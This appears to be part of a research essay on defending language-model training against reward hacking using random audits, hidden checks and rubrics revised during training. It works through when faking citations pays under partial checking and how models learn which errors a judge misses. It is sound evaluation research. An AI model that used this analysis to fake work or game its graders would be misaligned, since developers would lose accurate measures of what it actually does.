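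Suppose the harder task takes 20% more effort per unit, and the coin toss decides which task pays 1 per unit while the other pays nothing. Both tasks pay 0.5 per unit on average, so a worker who cares only about average pay does the easier one. A worker who dislikes risk enough does some of both to avoid ending up with nothing. By their formulas, a worker with a risk aversion of 1 puts 0.31 into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one. With a risk aversion of 4, the split is 0.23 and 0.19. A worker with a risk aversion below about 0.4 does only the easier task.

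The employer has to pay the worker extra for bearing this risk. Announced rates are therefore better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer cares too little about balanced effort. When balance matters, secret rates work well if the two tasks are almost equally hard, or if the worker strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are accurate. With many tasks, the employer can pay for a random few and save the cost of measuring the rest.

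### Random checks as a training reward

Ederer and colleagues rely on risk aversion, which training usually lacks. *DR Tulu*, for example, trains its model to maximise the expected rubric score. A criterion that counts in half of the training steps therefore has about the same average effect as one that always counts at half weight, though not exactly the same, because GRPO rescales rewards. Uncertainty about the weights is not enough reason to expect a model to balance its work across the criteria.

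A random check with a large penalty can still work, because the penalty lowers the average reward for faking. Suppose a model earns 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, and the evaluator checks one random citation, with a 40% chance of detecting a fake. Reports with only fake citations pass 60% of the time. Training makes honesty more common if honest attempts succeed 70% of the time, but favours faking on a harder task where they succeed only 50% of the time. A second check cuts the pass rate for fakes to 36%, which restores the incentive for honesty on the harder task. If honest attempts succeed only 20% of the time, the evaluator needs four checks.

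The detection rate may also fall below 40% as the model gradually learns which errors the judge misses. Choosing citations at random doesn't prevent this, because it only hides which citations the judge will check.

Yang and colleagues randomly drop some of a rubric's criteria at every training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes the model as never training on the same rubric twice. They compare the training judge with a stronger one, and also track the score on the full rubric to check that the model is still learning, because a method that only slowed training would also reduce reward hacking.

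Dropping equally weighted criteria at random leaves an answer's expected score almost unchanged, by the argument about averages. Any benefit must therefore come from something else, such as making it harder for the model to exploit one particular combination of criteria. Random dropping also can't protect an aspect that the original list omits, because it only selects from that list. *RubricArmor* instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, and it describes the two approaches as complementary.

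### How hidden checks lose their value

A hidden check stays informative only while its score is not used to reward the model or to choose between versions. The combined-feature tests in SpecBench and the logic puzzles with renamed trains could reveal gaming because, in the runs where they exposed it, the model was not rewarded for passing them.

Choosing the version of a model that scores best on a hidden check can by itself mislead a developer. Suppose 20 versions are equally good and the check has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best score will be about 3.7 points above the true level on average, and the developer may believe that training has improved the version that got it. The choice will also favour any versions that happen to exploit a flaw in the check.

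A developer who looks at the hidden score, changes the training data and tries again is also optimising against the check, though more slowly. To avoid this, the developer could use one held-out check to choose a version and a second, with new questions, to report how good that version is. If the developer rejects the version because of the second result and chooses another, the second check has also guided the choice and needs replacing.

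*EvoRS* (2026), a method that revises the reward while the model trains, uses a hidden audit of this kind. The part of the system that designs the reward doesn't know the audit's categories, so it can't write criteria to match them. In the creative writing audit, signs of reward hacking increased both with fixed rubrics and with an existing method of changing them, but stayed lower under EvoRS. Changing the criteria is therefore not enough by itself to prevent gaming, and a hidden check can show which method of changing them works better.

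### Rewriting the criteria during training

Researchers have tried adding missing criteria to rubrics as the model's faults appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky, so an answer that meets it gets full marks whether or not it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility.

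In their method, a model compares eight pairs of answers to each question, with each pair containing one answer from the model in training and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria, which count in the reward alongside the human-written ones. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to a standard set on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. The second column of results corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

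| Criteria used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed, human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Fixed, plus the same general requirements for every question | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human-written plus new, from comparison with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Human-written plus new, from comparison with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

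The new criteria raised the ordinary win rate by about 8 points over the fixed rubrics. Adjusted for length, the gain was 2.4 to 3.5 points, and the fixed rubrics did not improve on the untrained model. A fixed list of general requirements did almost as well on this measure as one of the two versions with new criteria. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from longer answers, which rubrics often reward.

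Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the direction in which training pushes the model can differ from the ideal direction. The limit is the total weight of the missing criteria multiplied by a factor that depends on the model. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit, but not necessarily the actual difference. If two missing criteria would push the model in opposite directions, adding only one could increase the difference. The proof assumes that each listed criterion has the right weight and that the judge applies it correctly.

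Because the new criteria come from differences between two answers, they can miss a fault that both share. The instructions tell the comparing model not to use its own knowledge to add criteria that neither answer suggests. If every answer omits the same safety warning, no new criterion will require it.

*DR Tulu* addresses part of this problem by showing web search results and several answers to the model that writes the criteria. That model writes some criteria that reward newly found information and others that penalise bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look precise. Without the new criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew during training. A higher reward didn't always mean better benchmark results, which is unsurprising when the criteria behind the reward keep changing.

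To limit the cost, the developers remove any new criterion on which all the answers score the same, and keep the ones that separate the answers most. But once they remove a criterion that every answer meets, the model is no longer penalized if it later stops meeting it. This decline may not happen quickly. When the developers continued one run both with and without its separate reward for citations, the two versions performed about equally well.

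More recent methods update the criteria faster or train the model that writes them. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the criteria-writing model and the answering model against each other at every step, on the grounds that updating once per pass through the data is too late. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the criteria-writing model on pairs of answers that the current criteria fail to tell apart. Like the Qwen team's case for verifiers that keep changing, these methods are based on the assumption that a fixed check loses its usefulness as the model improves.

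A criterion that separates answers well may still measure something unimportant. EvoRS provides some evidence that its revised reward avoids this problem, since the distinctions it drew between answers agreed with independent preferences. On a role-playing benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.5 before training, 62.0 after training with fixed rubrics and 66.4 after training with EvoRS.

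In these methods, the model writes its answers before anyone has written the new criteria, but over thousands of training steps it can learn what kinds of criteria tend to appear.

### What random choice cannot reach

Checking a random sample takes fewer resources than checking everything, but it deters faking only if the check can detect fakes. If d is zero in the audit condition, the expected loss from faking is zero however many checks the evaluator makes. If the evaluator detects only 5% of fakes, even checking all ten citations fails to deter faking, because the expected loss is about 4.0 and the saving is 5.

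Random sampling can only check what is in the output. A random sample of a report's citations, for example, can't include an important study that the report left out. An evaluator could find the omission by repeating part of the literature search, and could save money by doing this for only a few randomly chosen reports.

Nobody has any way to check some other aspects of AI output. There may be no reviewer who can tell whether a long argument in a new field is sound, or whether a program will be easy to adapt to needs nobody has imagined yet. Rewriting the rubric doesn't help if the model that writes the criteria can't recognise the fault either. Random selection can reduce the work of checking only once evaluators have a way to judge the aspect, as formal proof languages provided for derivations too long for anyone to follow reliably.
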